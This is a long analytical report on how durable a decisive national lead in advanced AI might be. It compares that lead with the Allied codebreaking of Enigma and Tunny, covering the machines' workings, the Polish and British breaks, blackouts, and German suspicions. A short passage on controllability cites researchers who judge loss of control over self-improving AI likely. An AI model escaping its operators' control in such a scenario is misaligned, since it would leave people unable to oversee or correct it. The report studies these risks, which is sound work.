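# How durable would a decisive lead in advanced AI be? Evidence from codebreaking and intelligence monopolies

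## What is claimed about a lasting AI lead, and why compare it with codebreaking?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, including research. Some strategists and heads of AI companies claim that the first state to build AGI and keep it under control would dominate its rivals for a long time, perhaps for good. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly out of a belief that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance.

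No state has yet held such a lead, so nobody can check the claim directly, but there are similar cases from the past. During the twentieth century, several governments learned to read their rivals' secret messages, which gave them a large, hidden advantage in knowledge, some briefly and some for decades. How they kept and lost those advantages is evidence about how long a lead in knowledge can last.

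### What the proponents say

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, "decisive strategic advantage", in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, written by Mateusz for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes the definition as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". That is a very high bar. Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the political outcome it wanted. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the opening essay of a series on how an AI-equipped state might come to dominate the world, uses a definition that is easier to check. It requires the ability, and the political will, to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing one's own. A lead that meets this definition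 is durable, because a leader with that ability can keep its rivals from catching up.

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the boldest widely read case that a lead in AI could be decisive. It argues that a state with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest humans, could run billions of automated scientists and go through decades of military progress in a few years. Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what such a gap does in battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition, with technology that Aschenbrenner puts 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. On this argument, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence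 could amount to a similar gap. If AI begins to speed up AI research sharply (an "intelligence explosion"), "a lead of mere months could be decisive", since months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a more guarded claim in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He argued that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips, and that if export controls kept those chips from China, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. He said it was unclear whether this would last, but saw "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead could become durable, because AI systems can help make smarter AI systems.

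Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (an AI entrepreneur) make a third version of the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They distinguish two kinds of lead. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons, while one with a "strategic monopoly" would also have overturned the nuclear balance and could decide its rivals' fate. They think a strategic monopoly is possible and might persist "for years—or indefinitely", but that no state should try for one, because rivals would sabotage the attempt before it succeeded.

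The most recent full statement is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues that tighter controls on chips and on copying might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" for the United States and its allies. The company describes an ongoing contest, not a race with a finish line. It expects the lead to compound, because more computing power allows more experiments, and experiments yield better algorithms. These texts are mostly firmer about how much a lead would be worth than about how long it would last.

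### Four things that have to be true

Mateusz splits the argument for racing into separate theses about whether a decisive AI is possible, whether it would be good for America to have it first, whether America could build it soon, and whether racing would still be the best policy once other countries react. The narrower claim, that the lead would last, also needs taking apart. It requires that

1. a lead arises, so that one state gets there clearly ahead of the others;
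2. the lead is large enough to matter;
3. the leader can use it, and is willing to;
4. rivals cannot undo it.

All of these have to hold together. If each had a 70 percent chance, given the ones before it, the whole claim would have a chance of about 24 percent. (The 70 is only an illustration. Nobody has good numbers here.)

Whether a large lead arises depends mostly on how fast AI improves. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* contrasts the older picture, in which an AI goes from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks, with the months to years that today's methods suggest. At that slower pace, several projects may advance at the same time without any of them getting far ahead. The researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point in the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of a reading group on Bostrom's book. He agreed that very fast changes in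 capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

How quickly a government could use an AI lead is a separate question. Anthropic expects a government to deploy a new targeting or hacking capability in "weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, whose book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is about how earlier technologies spread, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that electricity took decades to transform militaries, and did so mainly through communication, transport and logistics. Ding allows that AI could be different, especially if it accelerates its own improvement. So the disagreement is partly about whether AI is comparable to electricity, which the history of electricity can't settle.

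Rivals can undo a lead through diffusion, the spread of a capability by publication, trade, imitation, theft or independent rediscovery. AI capabilities can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities, and through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Anthropic attributes the closeness of Chinese laboratories partly to distillation and partly to loopholes in the chip controls. Despite the talk of dominance, Aschenbrenner expected China to steal the key algorithms unless American laboratories became much more secure. Proponents counter that diffusion could be stopped by lock-in, the use of a temporary lead to prevent rivals from ever catching up, either by cutting off their chips or by threatening their laboratories.

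### Months ahead, or times ahead

A "lead" can be measured in time or in capability, and people conflate the two when they argue about AI. A time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. A capability lead is how much more the leader can do than the follower at a given moment. If both sides follow the same growth curve, capability multiplies by *g* every year, and the follower is *T* years behind, then the leader is *g* to the power *T* times as capable.

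| Growth in capability per year | Time lead | Capability lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 2 times |
| 16 times | 12 months | 16 times |
| 16 times | 6 months | 4 times |
| 16 times | 3 months | 2 times |

At the faster rate, three months bring as much progress as a year at the slower one. If progress sped up from the slower rate to the faster one, a follower could cut its delay from twelve months to six and still see the capability gap double. The claim that months could be decisive rests on this arithmetic. If progress levels off, however, a follower can be years behind but only slightly less capable.

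The formula treats capability as one number. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that one country might lead on benchmarks while another leads in robotics, manufacturing or cyber defence; what matters is a specific difference in what one side can do to the other. The formula also assumes that the follower moves at the pace the leader once did. A follower who can copy moves faster, so its time lag is shorter than the time the leader took to make the same progress.

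According to Amodei's essay, the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced a model that performed nearly as well as American models 7 to 10 months older. Amodei guessed that better methods were making training about four times as efficient each year. At that rate, a gap of 7 to 10 months corresponds to a factor of roughly 2.2 to 3.2. This is roughly consistent with Amodei's other estimate that DeepSeek's model trailed by a factor of about two, which Amodei thought was generous to DeepSeek.

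### The assumption of control

The argument so far assumes that the leader's AI reliably does what its operators intend. Nobody has established that such AI, called controllable AGI, is achievable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion partly by views on this question. Proponents of the dominance doctrine and the extinction doctrine largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will be, but they disagree about whether the operators of a superintelligence could keep control of it.

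Many researchers doubt that people could keep control of highly advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues write that if people run an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research, at full speed, losing control is "highly likely and the default". In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that AI would give a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities leapt ahead extremely fast, since rivals could otherwise keep pace, and that the theoretical risk of losing control is highest during such a leap. By September 2026, Amodei was calling for slower gains in capability and naming loss of control among the risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Bauschard accuses him of forgetting that risk as soon as he turns to China and of treating Chinese AI as an obedient tool of the state. This seems a little unfair, since in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei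 writes that Chinese projects could dominate democracies "even if they avoid those risks".

It is still useful to assume that the leader can control its AI and ask separately how long its lead would last. If a lead would fade even for a leader whose AI obeyed perfectly, then winning the race is worth less than the racers think. But the assumption leaves out the time that a leader who takes the danger seriously would need for safety work, which shortens the usable lead. Aschenbrenner imagines a leader pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure that its systems are safe. That pause would take up half of a twelve-month lead, and a state with a two-month lead would lose it before the pause ended.

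### Advantages that survive disclosure

A secrecy-dependent advantage is one that a rival can remove once it learns of it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* similarly distinguishes covert capabilities, which rivals would neutralize if they knew of them, from public ones, which a state can reveal and still use. Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a public capability, and the essay's example of a covert one is a secret drone swarm held by an AI laboratory. A holder can make threats with a public capability, but can only use a covert one or keep quiet about it.

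The coalition's advantage in the Gulf War was public. Iraqi commanders could have read a full description of American guided bombs and night sights and still been unable to match them that year. Aschenbrenner's "industrial explosion" would be a public advantage on a far larger scale. If robots take over physical labour, growth might reach tens of percent a year. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 30 percent a year while the other grows at 3 percent, the first will be about ten times as large after a decade, and knowing all about its robot factories would not make the slower country safer.

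An AI lead would combine advantages that depend on secrecy with advantages that don't. Hacking depends heavily on secrecy. Anthropic describes its Claude Mythos Preview as able to find and chain together software vulnerabilities on its own, and reports that Firefox's developers, with access to the model, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A state that had kept the same model to itself could have saved such flaws for an attack, but would have lost the use of each one when somebody fixed it. Chips and factories remain useful even when rivals know about them. Training methods fall somewhere in between. A rival who learns of a method cannot switch off the leader's models but can start to imitate them, so disclosure shortens the lead without ending it.

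### Ciphers, keys and codebreakers

A cipher is a rule for turning a readable message into an unreadable one. The key is the secret setting that determines how the rule changes a particular message. In one of the oldest ciphers, the rule is to move every letter forward through the alphabet, and the key is the number of places to move. With a key of 3, ATTACK becomes DWWDFN. A recipient who has the key moves each letter back three places.

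Cryptanalysis is recovering the content of such messages without being given the key. This is trivial for the shifting alphabet, which has only 25 keys, but trying every key is usually impractical. A cipher that replaces each letter according to a jumbled alphabet has about 400 million billion billion possible keys. People still solve such ciphers in newspaper puzzles, because E is the most common letter in English and certain letters tend to appear together. Cryptanalysts look for a pattern that the cipher fails to hide, and once they find it, they have a method they can reuse.

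Cryptanalysts' success depends on secrecy. Military users change keys routinely, often every day, and after each change the cryptanalysts must find the new key, but they can use the same method. If the users suspect that the cipher itself has been broken, they can replace it, even without knowing how it was broken, and the method may immediately become worthless.

Signals intelligence, which includes codebreaking, means learning from intercepted communications and other transmissions. It also includes working out who is transmitting, from where and how often, which is useful even when nobody can read the messages. Radio made this work far easier, because anyone in range with a receiver can copy a message without the sender noticing. The most famous product of signals intelligence is Ultra, the British name for intelligence from high-level enemy ciphers in the Second World War.

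### How good is the comparison?

Proponents' comparisons are mostly about conquest. Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War, and Hendrycks and colleagues liken the holder of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Commenters in the reading group on Bostrom's book had already objected that the Spaniards also had disease and many local allies on their side. Such cases show what a big gap can do in battle, but they are much less informative about the question here, which is how long a gap lasts against a capable rival trying to close it.

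Codebreaking fits that question better. A breakthrough in cryptanalysis can be sudden, and the advantage it gives is knowledge, which a few people can hold and a spy can steal. It also has more uses than most secret knowledge, because decrypted messages can help admirals, diplomats and trade negotiators. The codebreakers' rivals were often great powers with able mathematicians of their own, as an AI leader's rivals would be.

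The comparison is weak in other ways. Codebreaking only provides information, such as where submarines are, whereas proponents expect AGI to design weapons and run factories as well. Codebreaking therefore probably understates what an AI lead could achieve. Other differences could make an AI lead either more or less durable than a codebreaking one. A rival could end a codebreaking advantage by changing a cipher, but it has no equivalent way to end an AI lead. However, codebreakers could keep their work secret. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would probably be too large to hide, and AI companies sell access to their models, whereas no codebreaking bureau sold access to its decrypts. The historical evidence is also biased, because historians can study only the successes that governments have admitted.

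The largest difference between AI and codebreaking is that AI might improve itself by doing AI research. Reading one cipher sometimes helped cryptanalysts break another, but decrypted messages never made the next generation of cryptanalysts cleverer. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models two rival economies competing in AGI and finds that, depending on the assumptions, either the follower catches up or a modest early lead compounds into extreme dominance. The history of codebreaking is good evidence about the forces that let a follower catch up, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI lead would compound.

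## How was the Enigma lead won and kept?

Enigma was the cipher machine that protected most of the German armed forces' secret radio messages before and during the Second World War. A Polish mathematician first broke the military version around the end of 1932, and the British and Americans were still reading it more than twelve years later, when Germany surrendered in 1945. In between, the codebreakers lost all or part of their lead at least half a dozen times. The Germans never concluded that anyone was reading Enigma regularly, but they kept tightening the system as an ordinary precaution, and a single change could make years of work useless overnight.

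### How the machine worked

To encipher a message, an operator typed it on a keyboard of 26 letters. Each keystroke lit one of 26 small lamps, and an assistant wrote down the letter on that lamp. Between the key and the lamp, the current went through three kinds of component:

1. The plugboard was a panel of sockets at the front, where short cables swapped letters in pairs. With a cable between A and C, pressing A had the effect that pressing C would otherwise have had.
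2. The rotors were three wheels with 26 contacts on each face and a maze of wires inside, so that a current entering at one letter left at another.
3. The reflector, at the far end, sent the current back through the rotors by a different route and then through the plugboard again to a lamp.

The right-hand rotor moved on one place at every keystroke and sometimes turned its neighbour too, so the substitution kept changing. In *Enigma*, the historian Jack Copeland gives the example of an operator who presses O eight times and sees Q, M, P, W, A, J, Y and R light up.

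Enigma could never encipher a letter as itself, because the reflector always returned the current along a different wire from the one it came in on. This design also made the machine reversible, so if O produced Q, then Q produced O at the same setting. A recipient with an identically set machine could decipher a message by typing in the enciphered text. This was convenient for the Germans, but the two properties also gave the codebreakers regularities to work with.

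Everyone on a radio network set up their machine each day from a printed table that covered a month. Each day's entry, the daily key, specified which rotors to use, their order, the plugboard connections and the position of a movable ring on each rotor, which determined when that rotor would turn its neighbour. For each message, the operator picked a new starting position for the rotors and sent it in disguised form ahead of the text.

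### Counting the keys

Miller (2019), in *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma*, a booklet published by America's National Security Agency, works through the arithmetic. In the commonest wartime arrangement, the Germans chose three rotors from a set of five, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible orders. Three rotors with 26 positions each have 26³ = 17,576 starting positions. With ten cables on the plugboard, the number of ways to connect them is

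26! / (6! × 10! × 2¹⁰) = 150,738,274,937,250.

The divisors remove differences that don't matter: the order of the six unplugged letters, the order of the ten cables, and which end of a cable goes where. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 1.6 × 10²⁰ keys. Testing them all at a million a second would take about five million years. Miller's total is higher, about 10²³, because it includes 676 ring settings, which codebreakers could work out after they had found the rest of the key.

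The jumbled alphabet of a newspaper puzzle has over two million times as many possible settings as Enigma had. Enigma's rotors contributed just 60 × 17,576 = 1,054,560 settings, and the plugboard multiplied that by 150 trillion. But the plugboard only swapped letters in pairs, and the pairs stayed the same for the whole message. The Poles and later the British got past it by finding patterns that it could not change.

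### The Polish break

The Polish Cipher Bureau hired three young mathematicians, Marian Rejewski, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski, in September 1932, and that autumn it assigned Rejewski to work on Enigma alone. Rejewski recalls in *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma* that he had a commercial Enigma, which lacked the plugboard, and a few dozen intercepted messages a day.

Rejewski exploited the way operators disguised each message's starting position. An operator chose three letters, typed them twice (in case of bad reception) at a setting that the whole network shared that day, and put the resulting six letters at the head of the message. The first and fourth of those six therefore stood for the same letter. If three messages began *dmq vbn*, *von puy* and *puc fmq*, Rejewski could link d to v, v to p and p to f. With about 60 messages from one day, he could follow every chain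 until it looped back to its start. Changing the cables would change the letters in the loops but not the loops' lengths, so the lengths depended only on the rotors.

Rejewski still needed to know how the Germans had wired the rotors. He wrote the encipherment of the six letters as six equations, but they had too many unknowns. Hans-Thilo Schmidt, who worked in the German army's cipher branch, had sold French intelligence the daily keys for September and October 1932, and the French passed them to Warsaw. The keys gave Rejewski one of the unknowns, the plugboard settings. The Germans then changed the order of the rotors every quarter, and the two months happened to fall in different quarters, so he could work out the wiring of two rotors by the same method.

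The last obstacle was the wiring between the plugboard and the first rotor. The commercial machine connected the letters in keyboard order, and Rejewski assumed that the military one did too. This mistake delayed him so long that the project nearly ended. Around the turn of the year he tried alphabetical order, which was correct. He later called the purchased documents the decisive factor. The French had also tried to interest the British in Schmidt's material in 1931, but according to Copeland, the British reportedly showed little interest and declined to share the cost.

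### How Poland fell behind

A Warsaw factory built copies of the military Enigma, and for several years the Poles read a great deal of German traffic. In a two-week count in early 1938, their success rate was 75 percent. Rejewski thought a few more staff could have raised it to 90 percent. But the Poles had to work constantly to keep up, because the Germans kept changing the system.

| Date | German change | Consequence |
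|---|---|---|
| 1936 | New rotor order every month, later every day | Much more work to find each key |
| November 1937 | New reflector | The Poles had to remake their catalogue of loop lengths |
| September 1938 | Operators chose the setting that disguised the starting position | The loop method failed on army and air force traffic |
| December 1938 | Two extra rotors to choose from | 60 rotor orders instead of 6 |
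| January 1939 | Seven to ten cables instead of five to eight | The new Polish machines failed more often |
| May 1940 | Operators enciphered the starting position once, not twice | All the Polish methods failed on nearly every network |

The catalogue covered all 105,456 settings of the original three rotors and let the Poles find a daily key in 10 or 15 minutes. It took them more than a year to compile, and they finished just as the Germans introduced the new reflector.

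The Polish codebreakers recovered from the change of September 1938 within weeks by inventing two methods. One was the *bomba*, a motor-driven machine containing the equivalent of six Enigmas, which ran through all 17,576 positions of one rotor order in about two hours. The other, Zygalski's idea, used stacks of paper sheets with about a thousand holes in each. The codebreakers laid the sheets over one another, shifted according to the day's messages, until a single hole showed through all of them and gave the setting.

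The Poles quickly worked out the wiring of the two extra rotors, because the Nazi party's intelligence service had carelessly kept to the old procedure on its own network. But they now needed sixty *bomby* and had only six. They also needed sixty sets of sheets, with about one and a half million holes in total, and had made two sets. As a result, they could read army and air force messages only on days when the Germans happened to use the three original rotors, about one day in ten. Rejewski describes this as a change in the quantity of the work, not its quality. The Poles still understood Enigma better than any other outsiders, but they couldn't manufacture the equipment they now needed.

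On 25 and 26 July 1939, with a German invasion looming, the Polish codebreakers showed their British and French counterparts everything they had on Enigma. Until then they had not told even the French, whose documents had made the break possible, that they had broken it. Dillwyn Knox, the leading British expert on Enigma, had found something like the Polish method but was stuck on the wiring between the plugboard and the rotors. It was the first thing he asked about. The wiring was in alphabetical order, which the British had never tried. Copeland thinks that without this meeting the British might not have learned the rotor wirings until May 1940, when they captured several machines in Norway.

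The British had more money and more people. By January 1940 they had made two complete sets of the sheets. They sent one in instalments to the Polish codebreakers, who were by then refugees in France. Over the following months of joint work, the British found 83 percent of the daily keys and the Poles 17 percent.

### The bombe

Knox had warned at the July meeting that the Germans might at any moment stop enciphering the starting position twice, and on 1 May 1940 they did so on all but one network. The British were reading air force messages again by 20 May, thanks to lazy operators who began a message with the rotors roughly where the previous message had left them. Meanwhile the mathematician Alan Turing had designed a machine, the bombe, that attacked the message itself and did not need the disguised starting position. It relied on a crib, a stretch of plaintext that the codebreakers guessed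 the message contained.

Cribs were easy to find once the codebreakers had read enough old messages. Weather stations repeatedly opened their reports with the same phrases, and one station confirmed every evening that its beacons were lit as ordered. The codebreakers first had to find where the crib belonged in the enciphered text. They slid it along the text and rejected any position where a letter lined up with itself, since Enigma could not encipher a letter as itself. A wrong position for a 25-letter crib passes this test with a probability of about (25/26)²⁵, or 0.375, so the test removes roughly five in eight wrong positions.

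Next came the plugboard. In a worked example, Turing lined up 25 enciphered letters with a German phrase meaning "no additions to preliminary report". Four of the positions show the idea:

| Position in the message | 2 | 5 | 10 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enciphered letter | A | A | I | A |
| Guessed letter | E | E | E | I |

At positions 2 and 5, A stands for E. Suppose the plugboard swapped E with an unknown letter *x*. Then the rotors must have turned *x* into A's plugboard partner at position 2 and turned that partner back into *x* at position 5. Without knowing A's partner, the codebreakers could wire two sets of replica rotors end to end, three steps apart, and look for rotor settings at which the pair turned *x* back into *x*. Positions 5, 23 and 10 form a second loop, from E to A to I and back to E.

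At a wrong rotor setting, a given *x* has about a 1 in 26 chance of surviving one loop. With three loops in the crib, the expected number of false survivors at each setting is about 26 × (1/26)³, or 1/676. By this rough estimate, the 17,576 positions of one rotor order produce about 26 false alarms, few enough to check by hand. This fits Copeland's remark that Turing's first design generally needed a crib with at least three loops.

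A correct guess at a few words thus eliminated the plugboard's factor of 150 trillion, and the bombe searched about a million rotor settings instead of 1.6 × 10²⁰ keys. Turing described the approach as making hypotheses about parts of the key and drawing conclusions from them until he reached a confirmation or a contradiction. Another mathematician, Gordon Welchman, added the "diagonal board", a grid of wires that used the fact that if the plugboard turned E into K, it also turned K into E. The board exposed many more contradictions, so the bombe could use cribs with fewer loops, or with none if the cribs were long enough. It also let the machine test all 26 possible values of *x* at once. The first bombe with this board began work in August 1940.

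The bombe worked only with the rotor wirings and a correct crib, and if the middle rotor had turned partway through the crib, the staff had to run the search again. The codebreakers found most of their cribs in messages they had already read, so the lead partly sustained itself, with each day's traffic helping them read the next. This also made an interruption more damaging, because it cut off the supply of cribs as well as the intelligence.

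### Many keys, many leads

Codebreakers had to break Enigma repeatedly because each network had its own daily keys, so finding the air force's key for a given day did not reveal the army's. According to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, Britain's codebreakers at Bletchley Park had defeated more than 200 networks by 1945, many of them only irregularly or temporarily. Success rates still varied widely late in the war. A November 1944 report lists 77 percent for air force traffic, 35 percent for the SS, 24 percent for the railways and 18 percent for the army, which was changing its call signs at the time.

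The British also broke the German services' keys at different times. Harry Hinsley, who had worked on naval intelligence at Bletchley and became the official historian of British wartime intelligence, gave the dates in a lecture, *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992). The British began reading air force keys regularly in the spring of 1940 and the main naval key in June 1941. They read the German army's keys in North Africa from September to November 1941, lost them in December, recovered one in April 1942, and from June read both with a delay of about a day. They never broke the naval key for distant waters.

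Success against one network helped with others. German operators sometimes sent the same message word for word on two networks, so a decrypt from the weaker one served as a crib for the stronger.

### Naval Enigma and captured papers

The German navy was much more careful than the other services. It chose its three rotors from eight, which gives 336 orders, and its operators disguised the starting position a second time by hand, using secret tables that replaced pairs of letters. Turing had worked out this procedure by the end of 1939, but he could not use this knowledge without the tables.

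The Royal Navy got hold of what he needed. In February 1940 it sank the submarine U-33, whose crew had orders to drop the rotors into the sea. *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024) says that one sailor forgot, and the British acquired two of the three rotors they lacked. They captured the last one later that year. *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park* (Erskine, 2008) lists the documents captured after the U-33 sinking. Those from a German patrol vessel taken in April 1940 let the codebreakers read six days of traffic, but somebody seems to have looted the ship before intelligence officers could search it properly. Frank Birch, the head of Bletchley's naval section, believed that without the looting they might have read naval Enigma continuously a year sooner.

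In March 1941 a raiding party took the keys for the whole of February from the trawler *Krebs*, and Bletchley used them to reconstruct the tables. The Royal Navy then planned operations to seize more keys, and captured those for June and July from two weather ships. From June the codebreakers could often read naval messages within an hour of intercepting them. The most famous capture, of the submarine U-110 in May 1941, contributed little, because Bletchley had already reconstructed the tables found on board.

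The tables mattered so much because bombes were scarce. In June 1941 Bletchley had five, of which only one was generally available for naval work, and one machine would have needed almost seven days to test all 336 rotor orders. Turing had invented a statistical method for comparing messages that cut the 336 orders to between 3 and 60, but he could use it only with the tables. When the Germans issued new tables in November 1941, the codebreakers had to use every working bombe on a single day's naval key.

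### The blackout of 1942

The next setbacks were worse. On 20 January 1942 the German navy replaced the codebook that submarines used to shorten their weather reports, depriving Bletchley of a major source of cribs. On 1 February the submarines in the Atlantic switched to an Enigma with a fourth rotor and a key that the British called Shark. Bletchley could not read Shark until 13 December, more than ten months later.

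The British had already worked out the wiring of the new rotor and reflector by the end of 1941. But the fourth rotor multiplied the number of settings by 26, and Turing's statistical method would have needed about 7,800 messages a day, far more than any four-rotor network ever sent. The codebreakers also had too few fast machines and hardly any cribs, so they could do very little with their knowledge of the wiring.

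The next edition of the weather codebook ended the blackout. Three men from a British destroyer took it from the sinking submarine U-559. Two of them, Anthony Fasson and Colin Grazier, drowned when the submarine went down, probably while trying to bring out a four-rotor Enigma that Bletchley did not need. The third, Tommy Brown, was a 16-year-old canteen assistant. The papers did not reach the codebreakers until 24 November, for reasons Erskine could not discover.

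The captured codebook was so useful because the Germans sent the same weather data twice. A submarine shortened its report with the codebook and then enciphered it with Enigma. A station on shore then broadcast the readings in a simpler cipher that Bletchley had been reading since February 1941. The codebreakers encoded those readings with the codebook to get the exact text that the submarine had enciphered.

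Bletchley nearly lost Shark again in March 1943, when the Germans issued another weather codebook. It warned the Admiralty that it might not be able to read Shark for months, but it was reading it again within nine days, using cribs from a second book that the men had saved from U-559. Between 10 March and the end of June, it solved the keys for 90 of the 112 days, although some solutions came a week or more late.

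The shipping losses caused by the blackout are hard to estimate. Before Bletchley broke the main naval key in June 1941, submarines sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month. In the second half of 1941, with convoys steering around them, the average was 120,000. For much of 1942 the submarines hunted off the American coast. Hinsley says that when they returned to the convoy routes in the autumn, with their key still unreadable, losses increased hugely. Sinkings fell markedly after Bletchley broke Shark, even though more submarines were at sea. But losses nearly became unsustainable again in March 1943, which Hinsley attributes to a submarine fleet too large for convoys to avoid. So the blackout may not explain all of the sinkings in the autumn of 1942.

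### Tunny and Colossus

The British also won a lead over a quite different German machine, which they called Tunny. It was a cipher attachment, made by Lorenz, for the teleprinters that linked Berlin with its senior commanders. Its twelve wheels generated a stream of apparently random letters, which the machine automatically combined with the message. In August 1941 an operator sent a long message twice with the same wheel settings but slightly different wording. Bletchley compared the two versions and recovered a long stretch of the stream. Bill Tutte, a young mathematician, used it to deduce the machine's structure, though nobody at Bletchley had seen one.

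The codebreakers needed electronics to find the wheel settings of the teleprinter ciphers quickly enough. Colossus, built by the Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers and working from early 1944, read an intercepted message from punched tape at high speed and counted how often a telltale statistical pattern occurred under each trial setting. An afterword to Rejewski's article explains that Colossus attacked these ciphers and not, as people often say, Enigma.

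Tunny produced fewer messages than Enigma, but they carried the orders and assessments of army groups and Berlin. Bletchley began regularly reading the link between Berlin and the German commander in Italy at the end of May 1943, and in March 1944 it broke the link to Gerd von Rundstedt, the commander in the west. This lead was no more secure than the Enigma one. When the Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944, Bletchley had temporarily lost access to Rundstedt's link, and it did not regularly read the army's new Enigma keys until 17 June. For the first 48 hours, the Allies learned nothing about the German army from decrypts. Because Bletchley had several leads at once, it could fill part of the gap from 8 June with decrypts from air force Enigma keys.

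### What it took to keep reading

The codebreaking effort grew enormously. In the 1930s the Polish team had three mathematicians, a small clerical staff and eventually six *bomby*. About 30 people assembled at Bletchley Park in September 1939, and by 1945 almost 9,000 worked there. Britain had 5 bombes in June 1941, about 70 two years later and around 200 by the end of the war. The number of Enigma decrypts more than doubled during 1942 and 1943, to some 84,000 a month.

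The United States took on much of the work against the four-rotor machine. By May 1943, the first two American bombes, Adam and Eve, were components spread over workbenches in Ohio. Wilcox's *The Secret of Adam and Eve* describes 800 naval staff building the machines day and night for three months without knowing their purpose. According to Dayton Codebreakers' *US Navy Cryptanalytic Bombe*, the finished model could complete a four-rotor run in twenty minutes. The US Navy built about 120 of them. ETHW's *Milestones:US Naval Computing Machine Laboratory, 1942-1945* reports that about 3,000 people operated them in Washington.

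Some of this growth came from success, since the Germans used more and more networks and the Allies wanted to read them all. But a good part of it was needed just to keep reading the networks they had already broken. A bureau that had every Polish method at the end of 1939 but developed no new ones could have read almost no Enigma traffic by the middle of May 1940. The bombe stayed useful for much longer, but only with more machines, faster designs and new cribs. Even in a good month, the codebreakers had to find each network's key again whenever the Germans changed it, which was normally once a day and, on some networks late in the war, every eight hours.

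## How do rivals discover a secret lead?

Germany could have ended the Allies' lead at any time by replacing Enigma. From late 1939 it had evidence that foreigners had been reading Enigma messages, and more evidence arrived over the next five years. German officers acted on some of it but kept the machine.

A rival may learn that a secret lead exists, how large it is, or how it works. A navy that knows only that its orders are leaking can hunt for spies, change its keys more often or send couriers. If it also knows how much is leaking, it can judge whether to replace tens of thousands of cipher machines during a war. If it knows the method, it might be able to stop the leak with a small repair instead.

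### Polish decrypts in German hands

Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a formerly top-secret study that America's National Security Agency (NSA) released in 2007, uses post-war interrogations, captured papers and internal British histories to reconstruct what the Germans knew about Polish work on Enigma. The work's cover name was *Wicher*, Polish for "storm". Soon after conquering Poland, the Germans caught a group of Polish codebreaking staff with papers that included decrypted German messages. One German officer remembered three messages from a cruiser in Spanish waters in 1937. Investigators also learned that the Warsaw bureau had a section under extraordinary security and had paid two mathematics students remarkably well.

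The prisoners admitted that Poland had broken Enigma but gave no details. German cryptologists therefore re-examined the system and found the weakness Rejewski had exploited, which was that each message's starting position was enciphered twice. But they thought an attacker would need a special machine or a very long punched-card operation, and they doubted that the Poles, who had in fact built six such machines, had carried out "so great a task".

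The Germans repaired the fault anyway in 1940 by stopping the double encipherment, and they standardized the use of ten plugboard cables. Ending the double encipherment defeated nearly all the Polish methods. The 1939 discovery therefore damaged the codebreakers' work, but it also reassured the Germans, who believed they had removed the only flaw.

Meyer writes that the Germans "were told, but not shown" that Enigma had been read. Later in the war, two Polish officers in a Hamburg prison camp volunteered that their bureau had read it for several years before 1939, but they had been too senior to know how. Most of the young mathematicians who did know had escaped. The Germans apparently caught some of them on the Spanish border but didn't realize who they were. The German expert sent to Hamburg returned with a vague account, and his colleagues concluded that any reading of Enigma was in the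 past.

### The scares of 1943 and 1944

German submarines met supply vessels and one another at points that headquarters set by radio. Between 3 and 11 August 1943, Allied forces turned up at every meeting point, a marked change from the previous weeks. That month the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, passed on a report that the Allies were currently reading the orders to submarines. The report came from an agent in a high position at the US Navy Department, whom the Abwehr considered its best in Washington. The German navy left open whether its orders were being read and preferred to blame radar and treason.

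Another hint came from an Allied prisoner in North Africa, who told his interrogators about a very large joint British and American "park" of punched-card machines, but nobody followed it up. Meyer takes the "park" to be a garbled reference to Bletchley Park.

The worst scare came in March 1944, when the Allies sank a submarine and the tanker *Brake* around a meeting point in the Indian Ocean. They usually sent an aircraft to "find" such targets first, to give the Germans an innocent explanation, but this time their cover was inadequate. The German navy reviewed its recent meetings at sea and quickly gave each submarine special cipher settings. These changes were precautions against the physical capture of cipher material. *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, an American naval history, records that they were not effective against cryptanalysis.

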